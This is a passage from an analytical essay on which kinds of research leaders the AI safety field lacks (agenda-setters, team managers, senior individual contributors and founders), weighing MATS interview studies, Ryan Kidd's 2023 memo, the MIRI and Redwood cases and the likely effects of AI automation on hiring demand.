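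So one support manager could open slightly more places than one new supervisor. But a support manager opens places only if there are supervisors to help and they use the time saved to take on more people. Many supervisors would prefer to use it for research.

### Does a research manager need to be a great researcher?

Ryan Kidd's claim that a great research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher is probably true of support managers. *About my Job* is by someone who spent 10 years as a technical product manager in financial services before joining MATS. It says that a manager doesn't always need a deep technical understanding of a project, since they can discuss it in the abstract and still help the researcher think about priorities, collaboration and uncertainties.

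However, the MATS researchers also had mentors who could tell them if the experiment was bad. A team's only supervisor needs to be able to do that. If the deception group's detector had learned to recognize fiction instead of deception, a manager who asked good questions about priorities might help the team finish its paper on time without noticing that the result was wrong.

Anthropic's two advertisements suggest that the requirements vary even for line managers who work with a separate research lead. In the older one, Anthropic asked for at least two years of management experience and treated a year of technical experience as a bonus. In the newer one, Anthropic asks for a background in machine learning or a related field and a record of leading highly technical teams, and expects the manager to maintain a deep understanding of the work. The technical requirements are higher in the newer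 advertisement, but they still don't include having done outstanding research.

People sometimes support Kidd's claim with a different one, that great researchers don't always manage well. The sociologist Robert Dingwall made this point in a webinar described in Social Science Space's *Evolving Door* (2016). Xing and colleagues found some evidence for it, as the trainees of more productive mentors were less likely to survive in academia. But this shows only that research ability isn't enough to make a good supervisor. All the good supervisors in the study might still have been good researchers.

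Kidd's claim therefore holds best when someone else judges the science. A manager who has to judge it alone should be a competent researcher, but doesn't have to be a great one. Employers who require a famous publication record for either job are probably turning away people who could do it.

### What a founder does that the other three roles don't

A group can have an agenda-setter, a team manager and several senior individual contributors but no money or legal existence. A founder has to provide both and persuade other people to depend on them.

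The founder first needs a reason to create a new organization beyond the usefulness of the research, because an existing organization might be able to do the same work with less trouble. A group that tests companies' AI models has a good reason to be independent of those companies. Researchers who want to continue a project their employer already supports would usually do better to stay.

Then the founder has to raise money, often before having any results to show. Suppose a founder and four researchers cost $1 million a year, and the first grant lasts 12 months. If it takes three months to hire the researchers and six months to get another grant, the founder must apply again after only three months of research. The second application, like the first, will depend heavily on whether funders trust the founder.

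The founder is also responsible for contracts, payroll, accounts and complying with employment law. An existing charity can take over much of this by acting as a fiscal sponsor, receiving the grant and employing the staff on the new group's behalf. But the sponsor usually can't give the group a purpose or convince a good researcher to leave a secure job to join it.

First hires matter more than later ones because nobody else can make up for a bad hire. If one of four researchers can't do the job, the group loses a quarter of its research staff, and the founder may spend a month dealing with the problem instead of raising money.

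A founder doesn't have to be an agenda-setter. The group could start by replicating important results or extending someone else's agenda, and develop its own questions later. But a group that never develops its own questions may have trouble explaining why it is separate from the organization whose agenda it borrowed.

New organizations can fail even if their research is good, for example because a funder changes priorities or the co-founders fall out. A founder who is very good at raising money can also keep a group going for years after its original purpose has disappeared, occupying researchers who could be more useful elsewhere.

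If the founder leaves in the first year, the organization may close, since the funders and staff were mostly relying on that person. After several years, the organization has money, staff and a reputation, so its board can appoint a director who couldn't have started it from nothing. A shortage of executives is therefore different from a shortage of founders.

### When a manager leaves to found an organization

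Founders often come from the same small group of experienced people as managers. Suppose a field has 10 managers who each supervise five people, and one leaves to found an organization with four posts. The field loses five places and gains four, so its total falls from 50 to 49. This assumes that nobody replaces the manager and, optimistically, that the founder can supervise four people while raising money.

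The loss is larger at first because the new organization takes time to set up. If it has no staff for six months, the field loses five places a month, or 30 place-months. If it then has four staff for a year, the field loses one place a month, or another 12 place-months, for a total of 42.

If one of the four becomes a manager and supervises five new people, the new organization has nine places, four more than the field lost when the founder left. At that size, it makes up the 42 lost place-months in ten and a half months, a little over 28 months after the founder left. If the organization had instead hired a manager who was already supervising five people elsewhere, those five places would have closed too, and the field would still be behind.

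Many new organizations never grow, so the chance of success matters as well. Over five years, an organization that grows on this schedule spends 42 months with nine places and gains 168 place-months, compared with the 42 place-months it lost early on. If a failed organization closes after 18 months and its founder immediately returns to managing five people, the field loses only those 42 place-months. In that case, founding is worth it on average if at least one attempt in four succeeds.

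Several things could make the trade better. The old employer might promote a contributor to replace the manager, which would reopen the five places and make the new organization's four almost entirely additional. The manager might have had only two people because the employer had no money to hire more. Or the founder might have been a senior individual contributor who supervised nobody, so leaving closed no places.

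These numbers don't account for some places being more valuable than others. Four people doing neglected work could easily matter more than five people extending a crowded line of research. People who argued in 2025 about whether AI safety undervalues founders could agree on every number here and still disagree.

### How incubators choose founders

Incubators help people start organizations, usually with training, advice and introductions to funders. Some look for existing teams, such as Y Combinator, the best-known program for technology startups. It mostly chooses founders who already have an idea, using a written application and a short interview. Entrepreneur First instead chooses individuals and helps them find a co-founder during the program.

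Researchers at Charity Entrepreneurship, now called Ambitious Impact, identify promising ideas for charities before the organization recruits founders to carry them out. Applicants go through several rounds of written questions, test tasks and interviews. Those accepted work on short projects with different partners before choosing a co-founder and an idea. Outside donors then decide whether to fund the resulting plan. Catalyze Impact, an AI safety incubator, has also accepted individuals and helped them look for co-founders and early funding.

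The test tasks can show whether someone quickly makes sensible decisions about an unfamiliar subject. Working with several partners is better evidence of how well a person takes criticism than an interview is, and the donors' decision is a real test of fundraising. None of this requires an outstanding research record.

The incubator can supply most of the plan for a charity that delivers a known health treatment, but a research organization has to keep revising its plan as results come in. At least one of its founders or first hires therefore needs to be able to set an agenda, and a program of a few months can't reveal much about that ability.

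Incubators also see little of how applicants manage staff, because the new organizations have no staff yet. Incubators could ask for references from people the applicant has supervised, and ask how many people the applicant supervises now and who would take over. An incubator that recruits mainly working managers could open new organizations while reducing the number of supervised places.

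## What hiring interviews report for each role

Much of the evidence about which of these people employers lack comes from two rounds of interviews by MATS. By early 2024, people often said that a lack of research leadership was the main thing holding AI safety back, and MATS began the first round to check whether this was true. It concluded in a footnote that the claim was "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". The claim mostly applied to mid-sized organizations with overstretched leaders, and even those organizations often needed soft skills more than new research ideas.

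### The 2024 interviews

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) is based on interviews with 31 people, which yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues conducted for MATS in the winter and spring of 2024. The interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders, social scientists and policy experts. All spoke anonymously, and the published account gives their combined view, so readers can't tell how many people held each opinion.

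The account sorts AI safety researchers into three types:

- **Connectors** are original conceptual thinkers who link theories about AI risk to experiments. Examples are Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research.
- **Iterators** are fast experimentalists who use each result to decide what to try next. Examples are Neel Nanda and Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to be useful researchers, but are best at managing people, running projects and communicating.

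Safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a long backlog of experiments to run and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Organizations with fewer than 10 staff also wanted Iterators most. They had little use for Amplifiers, because money was short and the founders could usually manage a few people themselves.

Organizations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted to hire Amplifiers, and the need seemed to become strong at around 20 staff. Several of these employers had looked for an Amplifier with strong research vision, but noticed that people with strong vision tended to be worse at compromise. They decided to hire a team manager with soft skills instead, because their existing leaders could set the research direction.

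Few employers wanted more Connectors, although most would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record. Small organizations usually already existed to pursue one Connector's ideas. One interviewee, asked whether their organization could use another "big ideas" hire, said the ideas would have to be really good, since many people with big ideas didn't have good ones. Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals within a few existing directions to many speculative new agendas. Universities rated Connectors more highly than companies and small organizations did, but still mainly wanted Iterators.

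Ryan Kidd, who edited the study, later gave another reason for the low demand. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said that "no one is hiring these people" because anyone good at the work is already well known and has a job, often leading an organization. If so, the lack of job ads for agenda-setters doesn't show that the field has enough of them.

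The rankings don't measure scarcity either. In a comment on the study, its lead author wrote that many interviewees wanted something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. Suppose 10 organizations each want 50 Iterators and one Connector, and the field has 450 suitable Iterators and two Connectors. Connectors would be scarcer, since the field could fill only 20% of the Connector posts but 90% of the Iterator posts. Yet the average organization would be missing five Iterators and less than one Connector, so it would probably rank Iterators first.

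Another commenter compared asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. The lead author replied that the study deliberately included little about what new organizations would need. The study therefore leaves out many of the places where an additional agenda-setter would work.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the ranking for AI companies. The team considered managers its most important hire at the time and expected management capacity to limit its growth. The lead author saw no conflict, because one manager makes room for five to ten Iterators. A team could want many more Iterators than managers and still need to hire the manager first.

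### The interviews of late 2025

John Teichman conducted all 23 interviews for the successor study, mostly with founders and people who led teams or programs. MATS describes the study as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Interviewees reported that talented junior researchers were plentiful, but that a senior researcher could mentor only a few before the quality of mentoring fell.

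Employers were also very cautious about hiring, because they had nobody to spare to help a new researcher who needed a lot of support. They gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate or to an endorsement from a trusted colleague. Some complained that three-month fellowship projects were often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who did well only under close supervision.

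Some larger organizations had capacity for more people, but internal headcount rules prevented them from hiring. Another supervisor wouldn't have created any places there until the rules changed.

The role changes partway through MATS's argument that a shortage of supervisors makes hiring selective. The argument goes from a shortage of team managers to the conclusion that employers must hire people who need little supervision. That conclusion makes sense, but it describes senior individual contributors. MATS then says these hires are typically researchers who can set agendas. This doesn't follow from the shortage of supervisors, because an experimentalist who can run a hard project alone needs no more supervision than an agenda-setter does.

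The change of role affects what would solve the problem, because hiring a senior individual contributor still leaves the next junior applicant without a supervisor unless the new hire agrees to be one.

At the time of the interviews, technical employers still strongly preferred Iterators. MATS suggests that producing agenda-setters might nevertheless help the field more than producing more people to work on existing agendas. This could be true even if no employer had a vacancy for an agenda-setter.

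Most of the technical organizations interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. However, MATS described Connectors in 2024 as people who link theory to experiments, and in the later study as people who "create entirely new research paradigms". This change in definition could explain some of the apparent change in employers' attitudes.

### Employers outside the MATS studies

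The training organization BlueDot asked more than 10 hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications what they needed. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the main difficulty was finding people who could "own and lead work independently" and who cared deeply about AI risk. Its composite profile of a "research lead" describes a recognized expert who takes research from the first question to publication and asks questions that open up new directions.

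BlueDot's profile of a research lead doesn't mention managing anyone. The same article's profile of an engineering lead requires having led and grown a team, so the omission may be deliberate. The research profile fits a senior individual contributor with some ability to set a research agenda. BlueDot presents the profiles as illustrations, and ends the article by recommending its own course to people who want to enter the field.

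*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a larger survey, in which Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 people who ran leading organizations in the field. Respondents found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. None of the four research roles is on that list, although a chief of staff needs some of a founder's organization-building skills. This is evidence against research leads being the field's worst shortage, but it is not very strong, because Barnes was writing a short newsletter for job hunters and gave only the main patterns.

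Rohin Shah's account of hiring at Google DeepMind is more direct evidence about agenda-setters. Shah, whose 2021 advice separated research leads from contributors, heads the company's AGI safety and alignment team. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he said the team had plenty of ideas and knew what it needed to do. He said the harder part was adding safety improvements to Gemini, the company's main AI model, while still meeting perhaps a hundred other requirements, such as speed or performance in other languages.

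Over the previous year or two, the team had therefore begun to need more people who wanted to "do the obvious thing and land it". In the terms Shah used in 2021, this sounds more like a shortage of contributors than of leads. The work still requires careful evaluation and some research taste, so it would probably best suit an experienced engineer who needs little supervision.

Shah was describing one large company, whose needs may be unusual. Small organizations don't have to fit their research into a product like Gemini. MATS also found that AI companies mostly fill these implementation jobs with engineers they already employ, who know their systems, so training more people outside the companies might do little to help fill them.

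### Research managers and founders in 2026

In January 2026, 80,000 Hours plausibly suggested that research managers might be scarce because people who enter AI safety to have an impact generally want to do research themselves, not manage someone else's. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*, an essay about the job, describes wanting to help others as the most important attitude and says a manager doesn't need to want to do research. Training programs that select people for their interest in research may therefore miss good candidates for management.

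Kidd added in the podcast interview that employers want a great people manager who is also an experienced researcher, which he compared to hitting two bullseyes. He said that some people at OpenAI managed 10 to 20 others, and that one person in Anthropic's alignment science group had 18 direct reports. That is well above the five or six that seem reasonable for someone who also does research. Either these managers were overloaded or their staff needed less supervision than junior researchers do.

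Kidd concluded that fast-growing organizations need new staff who will soon rise to "be research leads, be managers and so on", and he also mentioned people who could head new teams. He lists research leads and managers as different jobs, but describes the lack of people for all these jobs as one constraint.

The spring 2026 review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also described research managers as especially hard to find. It expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships during 2026, even though many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. At five people per manager, the field would need 400 to 500 managers to supervise them all. 80,000 Hours estimated that the whole field had only a little over a thousand people in 2025. Some fellows will leave the field or complete more than one fellowship, so the number of managers needed is lower, but it could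 still be hard to reach.

For leaders and founders, the review found anecdotes but no systematic data. Its guess is that the number of AI safety organizations founded each year is in the low tens, and it found no incubator that had published evidence of too few promising founders. A lack of leaders can also be hard to see from outside, because when an organization can't find a suitable director, one of its researchers may fill the vacancy out of duty.

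80,000 Hours says the field lacks founders, and points to the money available for new organizations, especially companies working on interpretability and security. Kidd also thinks founders are strongly needed. In the podcast, he said applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70% a year, while the field was growing by about 25%. He attributed the gap mostly to employers' high standards, and perhaps also to a shortage of founders. A shortage of managers could produce the same gap, so these growth rates don't show that founders in particular are scarce.

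Unfilled posts are also ambiguous evidence. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One organization received 670 applications for one special projects job. A hiring manager said they routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed qualified to advance immediately, yet some posts in the field stayed open for months.

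One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Some organizations said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. Many of the applicants in the study came from operations, policy or communications, so it provides little evidence about researchers. But it shows that a post can stay empty while people who might be able to do the job are applying.

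Demand may also be growing because of proposed audit requirements. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a proposed Massachusetts law that would require annual audits of AI companies' safety practices and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Irwin that very few people could answer the technical and governance questions involved. In August, 金融界 quoted Beth Barnes of METR as having far more work than her staff could cover. Neither specified a role, but evaluations on a fixed schedule would probably need senior individual contributors and team managers more than new research agendas.

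### How AI automation changes demand

Teichman's interviewees thought AI was already making experienced people more valuable. Senior engineers noticed when an AI system had written badly designed code and told it what to fix. Junior engineers often accepted the code, and somebody had to rewrite it later. Organizations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

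This could help senior individual contributors at first and hurt them later. MATS said, in reply to a question about the study, that AI companies still wanted Iterators but expected AI to replace much of Iterators' work within a few years. It said the companies were looking for people who were part Connector and part Iterator, or at least for Iterators with "extreme research taste". AI models have since beaten experienced researchers at some short experimental tasks, as in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests. Researchers whose main strength is running experiments quickly therefore have more reason to worry than those who are good at choosing which experiments to run.

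Faster execution should make a good agenda-setter more valuable, because a group that completes a year's experiments in three months needs to know sooner what to do next. But instead of hiring a second agenda-setter, the group might only need the existing one to spend more time on the agenda and less on fundraising. So employers could be right that Connectors will become more valuable and still advertise few jobs for them.

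Kidd instead forecast that Amplifiers would probably be the type most in demand within a year or two. He argued that as AI systems take over technical work, skill at managing people and building networks will become the main constraint on research. The organizations MATS interviewed had similar expectations of AI but thought the change would favor people with new ideas. Both forecasts could come true, since a type can become more valuable without becoming the one employers most often want to hire.

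One difficulty with Kidd's forecast is that if AI replaces junior researchers, there will be fewer people to manage. Suppose the nine-person deception group replaces three of its five contributors with AI agents. The team manager now handles the careers and conflicts of two people instead of five, but someone has to check much more experimental work, which a strong experimentalist with no staff could do and an executive coach couldn't.

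80,000 Hours expects the field to rely increasingly on experienced managers who can oversee AI output and coordinate teams of people and AI systems. These managers would need enough technical judgment to recognize a bad result. Automation may therefore increase demand for managers who can judge research and reduce demand for those who mostly provide support.

Cheaper research labor could let founders start with two employees instead of five. More people might then be able to found an organization, but they would still have to persuade funders to trust them.

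### The findings by role

MATS didn't ask employers about the four roles directly. The table gives the closest finding for each.

| Role | MATS interviews, early 2024 | MATS interviews, late 2025 | Other reports, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setter | Few employers wanted another Connector, unless the person had a strong record | Most technical organizations expected Connectors to gain value within two years | Shah's team had plenty of ideas; Kidd said good Connectors already had jobs |
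| Team manager | Organizations of 10 to 30 staff put Amplifiers first | Too few senior people could supervise juniors; headcount rules held back some large employers | 80,000 Hours and the spring review both described research managers as hard to find |
| Senior individual contributor | AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators | Employers favored people who needed little supervision | BlueDot's hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently |
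| Organization founder | The study deliberately said little about new organizations | No separate finding | 80,000 Hours and Kidd saw a need; the spring review found no solid evidence |

### Types describe strengths, not jobs

The table depends on matching Connectors with agenda-setters, Iterators with senior individual contributors, and Amplifiers with team managers. This match is rough. For example, the 2024 MATS study uses Chris Olah as an example of an Iterator, but Rogers-Smith's career guide names him as a model of someone who sets novel agendas. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Olah may have developed his agenda by doing many experiments and following up on what he found.

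MATS also classifies Nanda as an Iterator, yet he leads a team and moved it to a different research agenda. Dan Hendrycks, another Iterator in the study, co-founded the Center for AI Safety. Christiano is easier to classify, since MATS considers him a Connector and Rogers-Smith considers him an agenda-setter, but he also founded the Alignment Research Center.

An employer who told MATS that it wanted experienced Iterators might therefore have been glad to hire a researcher like Olah. According to the 2024 study, Iterators with enough experience often do well in jobs that seem made for Connectors. The finding that few employers wanted Connectors shows that employers had little interest in people who start from theory, but it is weaker evidence that they had enough people to set research agendas.

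Amplifiers are an even looser match for team managers, because the type includes communicators and project managers. MATS describes its research managers as amplifiers, although mentors supervise the research there. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, an essay recommending short-term research management jobs, describes a similar role at other fellowships. One research manager supports five groups but doesn't supervise them. Each group has its own mentor and three or four junior researchers.

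The two MATS studies may describe shortages of different kinds of managers. In 2024, growing organizations wanted people with soft skills who didn't need to be especially good at generating research ideas. In late 2025, they were short of senior researchers who could mentor juniors. A former project manager could help with the 2024 shortage but not the later one.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

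The samples are small, especially for comparing kinds of employer. Kidd described the 31 people in the 2024 study as lab leads and hiring managers, but the published account also lists funders, social scientists and policy experts. If the interviews were spread evenly over AI companies, small organizations, growing organizations, universities, funders and governance groups, there would be about five for each, few enough that one more could have changed a ranking. MATS also doesn't say how many technical organizations were in the majority that expected Connectors to become more valuable.

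MATS has an interest in the answers, since it trains AI safety researchers and relies on donors who want the field to have more of them. It also employs research managers, so it may notice a shortage of them partly because it has trouble hiring its own. But some of its findings are awkward for a training program. In the 2024 study, MATS warned that too many inexperienced Connectors were applying to programs like its own, and in the later one it found that employers had plenty of talented junior candidates and too few people to supervise them.

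A more serious problem is that several reports of a shortage rely on Kidd. 80,000 Hours based its piece on a conversation with him, though it said that other leaders had similar views. The essay recommending contract jobs cites him for its claim that the field lacks research managers. The spring review acknowledges that it relies heavily on Kidd and MATS, except in its section on grantmaking. A reader who found all three might think they had identified the shortage independently.

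The spring review also cites BlueDot research as confirming the need for senior researchers who can work independently and mentor juniors. If this refers to BlueDot's interviews with hiring managers, they support only the need for independence. In the published profiles, the engineer helps junior colleagues, but the research lead has no mentoring duties. The clearest evidence from outside MATS of a shortage of research managers is the comment from Anthropic's interpretability team, which described its own needs in 2024.

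## How a single shortage claim shifts between roles

The year before MATS's first interviews, Ryan Kidd argued in a memo, *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (May 7, 2023), that the field should pursue more lines of research at the same time. He wrote that the main thing preventing this was a lack of high-quality "research leads", a phrase he put in quotation marks.

The memo is a list of short discussion points, so it would be unfair to hold it to the standard of a study. But Kidd gave his evidence, which many people who make shortage claims don't, so readers can check which role each piece concerns. Most pieces concern only one role, and the role varies.

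### Why Kidd wanted more leads

Research is serial when each step has to wait for the previous one, and parallel when several groups work at once. Kidd worried that powerful AI might arrive before the existing teams could get through the work serially. He also wanted the field to have more plans and to pursue agendas with "decorrelated failure modes", meaning they would fail for different reasons. Ten teams that share one agenda would probably all fail if its main assumption were false. This part of his argument therefore implies a need for agenda-setters.

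Kidd's other reasons concern different roles, including founders or executives. He wrote that many new funders needed chief executives and chief technology officers who understood and cared about alignment, and might settle for worse candidates. He also thought alignment organizations should stay small, because an organization that outgrows its capacity to manage research dilutes its vision.

The advice to stay small makes the role of managers in the argument unclear. If organizations should stay small because they can't manage more people, the field has to grow by adding organizations, and each new one needs a founder. But with plenty of managers, existing organizations could grow safely, and the field would need fewer founders. A funder could reasonably spend money on finding either founders or managers, but the memo doesn't make clear which it recommends.

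### Sorting the evidence by role

Kidd supported the claim about leads with four observations about employers.

| What Kidd observed | Role that seems to be missing | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research shrank, partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers | Team manager | Redwood had hired too many researchers too soon |
| People had founded few alignment organizations despite massive interest | Organization founder | The interested people lacked money or experience |
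| The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hired five people after one researcher joined | Agenda-setter or team manager | MIRI had already decided to back a new team |
| Anthropic was hiring a lot, but safety teams there and at other AI companies were still small | None in particular | The companies had other priorities |

The Redwood example is the most specific, because Kidd named the missing role. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, described the problem differently in reply to public criticism of Redwood that spring. He thought its most important mistake was trying to grow too quickly, which put stress on leaders with relatively little management experience. Two people at its main funder had warned him about this several times. He expected each person to be managed better with a smaller staff.

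These accounts are compatible. If Redwood had more researchers than its managers could supervise, it was short of managers at its current size. Kidd's description suggests solving this by hiring managers, while Thomas's suggests growing more slowly, so that there are fewer researchers to supervise.

Thomas added that Redwood grew too quickly partly because it hadn't stated clearly enough what kind of research it was trying to produce. Deciding what research to produce is an agenda-setter's job, so even the clearest example of a manager shortage may have begun as a problem with the agenda. More managers alone might have helped Redwood carry out its plan more smoothly, but the plan would still have been unclear.

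The small number of new organizations suggests a shortage of founders, as Kidd inferred, but it could have other causes. There could be too little money to pay salaries even if many people are interested in the field, though Kidd said new funders were looking for people to run things, which makes this explanation less likely. Many people may also have been able to found an organization but preferred to do research.

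Thomas separated these possibilities better in another forum answer. He listed three things that might limit alignment research: too few tractable projects, too few institutions where people could work on them, and too few people who would do the work if a good institution existed. He guessed that the field then had about 100 people and that another 30 to 100 would join if the right institutions existed, though he called these numbers very rough. On those guesses, founders could have grown the field by 30% to 100% without anyone training new researchers. Thomas was running an alignment research institution himself.

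The small size of AI companies' safety teams doesn't show which role, if any, is scarce. A team could be small because nobody could manage more people, because good researchers were hard to find, or because executives preferred to spend the money on products. To use the small teams as evidence of a shortage of leads, Kidd would have needed to show that the companies had approved positions for leads and couldn't fill them.

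### What happened to the team at MIRI

MIRI, a nonprofit then best known for theoretical alignment work, had not hired for a long time when Vivek Hebbar joined. Kidd wrote that it then immediately hired five people. This looks like strong evidence for the value of one lead, since Hebbar's arrival apparently created five jobs.

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a written conversation about the project, appeared a few months later. Kwa had been on Hebbar's team, Bird Concept and Raemon were forum users who asked questions, and several of Kwa's teammates also took part. By their account, Kwa and Peter Barnett were on the team with Hebbar when it began in September 2022. Two more people joined around January, and Jeremy Gillen said he joined in May. If these are the five people Kidd meant, they arrived over about eight months.

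Kwa joined because he was impressed with Hebbar and wanted to speed up Hebbar's work. He was also betting on Hebbar's collaboration with Nate Soares, who ran MIRI and loosely mentored the team. Kwa said that understanding Soares's research style and views was "the entire point of the project". In the terms used here, Soares was closer to the agenda-setter, and Hebbar was the colleague others wanted to work with.

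The team also had little supervision. Soares talked with its members for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said that would be harder for him. Barnett thought the team often lost several months on work that Soares didn't consider promising. A manager who met the team weekly and knew what Soares wanted might have prevented some of that.

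Kwa wished that someone on the project had had more research experience. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and according to Kwa nobody else had more than a year and a half of experience. Near the end, an experienced outside researcher pointed out enough problems to the team that Kwa said he would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. The team could therefore also have used a senior individual contributor.

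The members disagreed about how well the year went. Kwa was underwhelmed by the output and found the process frustrating. Gillen agreed that the project failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment, but said he had learned more in his months there than in any other part of his life. Hebbar was still somewhat excited about a direction he credited to Soares's mentoring.

Kidd wrote his memo before any of this was public, and he was right that hiring followed Hebbar's arrival. But his evidence was that one researcher's arrival led to more jobs, not that those jobs had the leadership they needed. Someone who knew the whole story could use this small team to argue that there is a shortage of agenda-setters, managers or senior individual contributors.

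### What "research lead" seems to mean in the memo

After the observations about employers, Kidd explained why leads matter. He wrote that continually useful research depends on "owning" a threat model (an account of how AI could cause harm) and a theory of change (an account of how the research would prevent that harm). Someone who owns them understands them well enough to revise them and doesn't just accept another researcher's version.

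He gave three reasons why this matters in alignment:

- Researchers have less "ground truth" to check their work against than scientists in most technical fields do.
- Much of the work that is ready to start could also help people build more powerful AI, so someone has to weigh the benefits against the risks.
- New kinds of AI system can change the threat model, and with it the research that is worth doing.

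All of this describes an agenda-setter. A team manager can make sure that people finish their projects without being responsible for the threat model, as long as someone else is.

Kidd's memo also links to the section on types of alignment work in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*. That guide's definition of a lead doesn't include managing people. If Kidd was using that definition, Redwood's trouble finding research managers isn't evidence of a shortage of leads. If his definition also included managers, the passage about owning a threat model describes only some of the people he had in mind.

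The memo hardly mentions senior individual contributors. Kidd compared leads with "research contributors/engineers", whom he considered relatively easy to train or hire. His examples of training were MLAB (Redwood's machine learning bootcamp) and ARENA (a similar course). He thought these could run on a large scale because they rely on machine learning tutors, who are plentiful, rather than scarce alignment researchers.

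Such courses can teach beginners to run experiments, but they can't quickly produce someone with ten years of experience who notices that a good result came from a flaw in the test. If everyone is classed as either a lead or a contributor, both people count as contributors unless the experienced one also proposes projects. Yet when MATS asked employers in 2024, many most wanted experienced experimentalists.

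Kidd made two more comparisons that seem to concern different roles. He wrote that leads attract outside money, which is mainly a founder's ability, although a well-known agenda-setter can also win grants. He also thought that contributors didn't need to be as "value-aligned" as leads, meaning as committed to reducing risk. A funder might reasonably require that commitment of an agenda-setter or founder but care less about it in a support manager.

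### The most favorable reading

Suppose a research lead were one person who had an agenda, managed people working on it, did difficult research, and founded an organization if no existing one was suitable. A shortage of such people would then explain why Redwood had trouble with managers, why so few organizations existed, and why one arrival mattered so much at MIRI.

This reading suits Kidd's goal. If the field grows by adding small groups, each new group needs all four abilities but may have money for only two or three people.

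Some people combine several roles. Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI lists as a former research lead, joined as a research manager in the summer of 2023, then founded the institute's technical governance team in February 2024 and led it. But MIRI already had money, staff and legal status, so founding a team there was easier in some ways than starting an organization from nothing.

Kidd's evidence doesn't show that the field needs more people who combine all four roles, because each example shows at most one part missing. Redwood lacked managers, by his account, but already had founders and funding, so someone who could only manage would have been useful there. MIRI went ahead with hiring although Hebbar and Soares divided the leadership. The lack of new organizations might mean that nobody could fill all four roles, but co-founders often divide the work.

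Better evidence would be a group that had tried to hire separate people for the separate jobs and failed because the work needed one person to do them all. This could happen if, for example, an agenda-setter and a founder disagreed about what to tell funders, or a manager kept misunderstanding an agenda that existed mostly in someone else's head, as seems to have happened between Soares and the team. Kidd gave no such example.

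In his memo, he even suggests dividing the work among a team of a theorist, an empiricist and a "distiller", who explains the ideas clearly. He compares them roughly to a company's chief executive, chief technology officer and chief operating officer. If such a team can lead research, the field needs three people with complementary abilities, who are much easier to find than one person with all of them.

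Compatible researchers may be hard to find. In a discussion under *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a commenter with academic experience guessed that two competent researchers interested in the same general topic have a 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000 chance of making each other more productive on a new problem. They would need to think about it in similar ways and get along. If that guess is roughly right, one person who can do two jobs is worth a lot. But the same commenter thought research groups undervalue good managers, and suggested having someone "people-oriented" to coach and coordinate. That manager wouldn't need to share the researchers' way of thinking as closely as a second researcher would.

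A reader could also make the claim consistent by using Kidd's description of contributors as a "serial bottleneck" and leads as a "parallel bottleneck". He seems to have meant that more contributors speed up an existing line of research, while more leads allow new lines to start. A lead would then be anyone whose arrival lets another line of research begin. But that makes the claim that too few leads are preventing new lines almost true by definition, and a funder couldn't learn from it whether the next line needs an idea, a supervisor or a grant.

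### Which role mentorship would train

Kidd proposed mentorship and a group of fellow researchers as the best ways to produce leads faster. Mentors give quick feedback and know many things they haven't written down, so their students can avoid predictable mistakes. Students should learn how the mentor thinks and then criticize it ("download, but don't defer"). To help people form research agendas sooner, Kidd also recommended an exercise in which one person proposes a plan and another tries to break it.

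Most of this would train agenda-setters. Learning to avoid mistakes would also help someone become a senior individual contributor. The career guide that Kidd linked to similarly says that mentorship from a great researcher and practice in a good environment matter most for becoming a good research lead.

A student in such a program wouldn't learn much about managing people, because someone else manages the student. The student also wouldn't have to raise money, hire staff or run an organization. The proposed remedy therefore fits Kidd's argument about threat models much better than it fits his evidence about Redwood or the lack of new organizations.

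The mentors, however, do get practice at supervision. Kidd's *Talks & Presentations* lists a June 2024 talk to the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese group, in which he said that mentors need research assistance, people to hire, help with expanding their projects, and management experience. A mentorship program can provide all four. By then MATS had given research training to 213 students, whom it called scholars, and supervision practice to at most 47 mentors, some of whom presumably already knew how to supervise.

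A program like this also needs supervisors before it can train anyone. *AGI safety career advice* calls alignment "mentorship-constrained" and advises beginners to find the best mentor they can, possibly outside alignment, since most of the best mentors weren't yet working on it. If the field has too few supervisors, it can't train many agenda-setters through mentorship unless it uses supervisors from outside the field. Supervision would then be the more urgent shortage even for someone who mainly wanted new agendas. By late 2025, MATS was describing the problem as a lack of senior people to supervise juniors.

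In the same 2024 talk, Kidd said MATS aimed to grow the field by placing people on AI companies' safety teams, producing research leads, and founding new organizations. He listed research leads and new organizations as separate goals. If producing a lead doesn't also produce a founder, the small number of organizations is no longer direct evidence of a shortage of leads. It could still be indirect evidence if Kidd thought leads usually go on to found organizations, but someone would need to check how often they do.

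### "Any of the roles" and "all of the roles"

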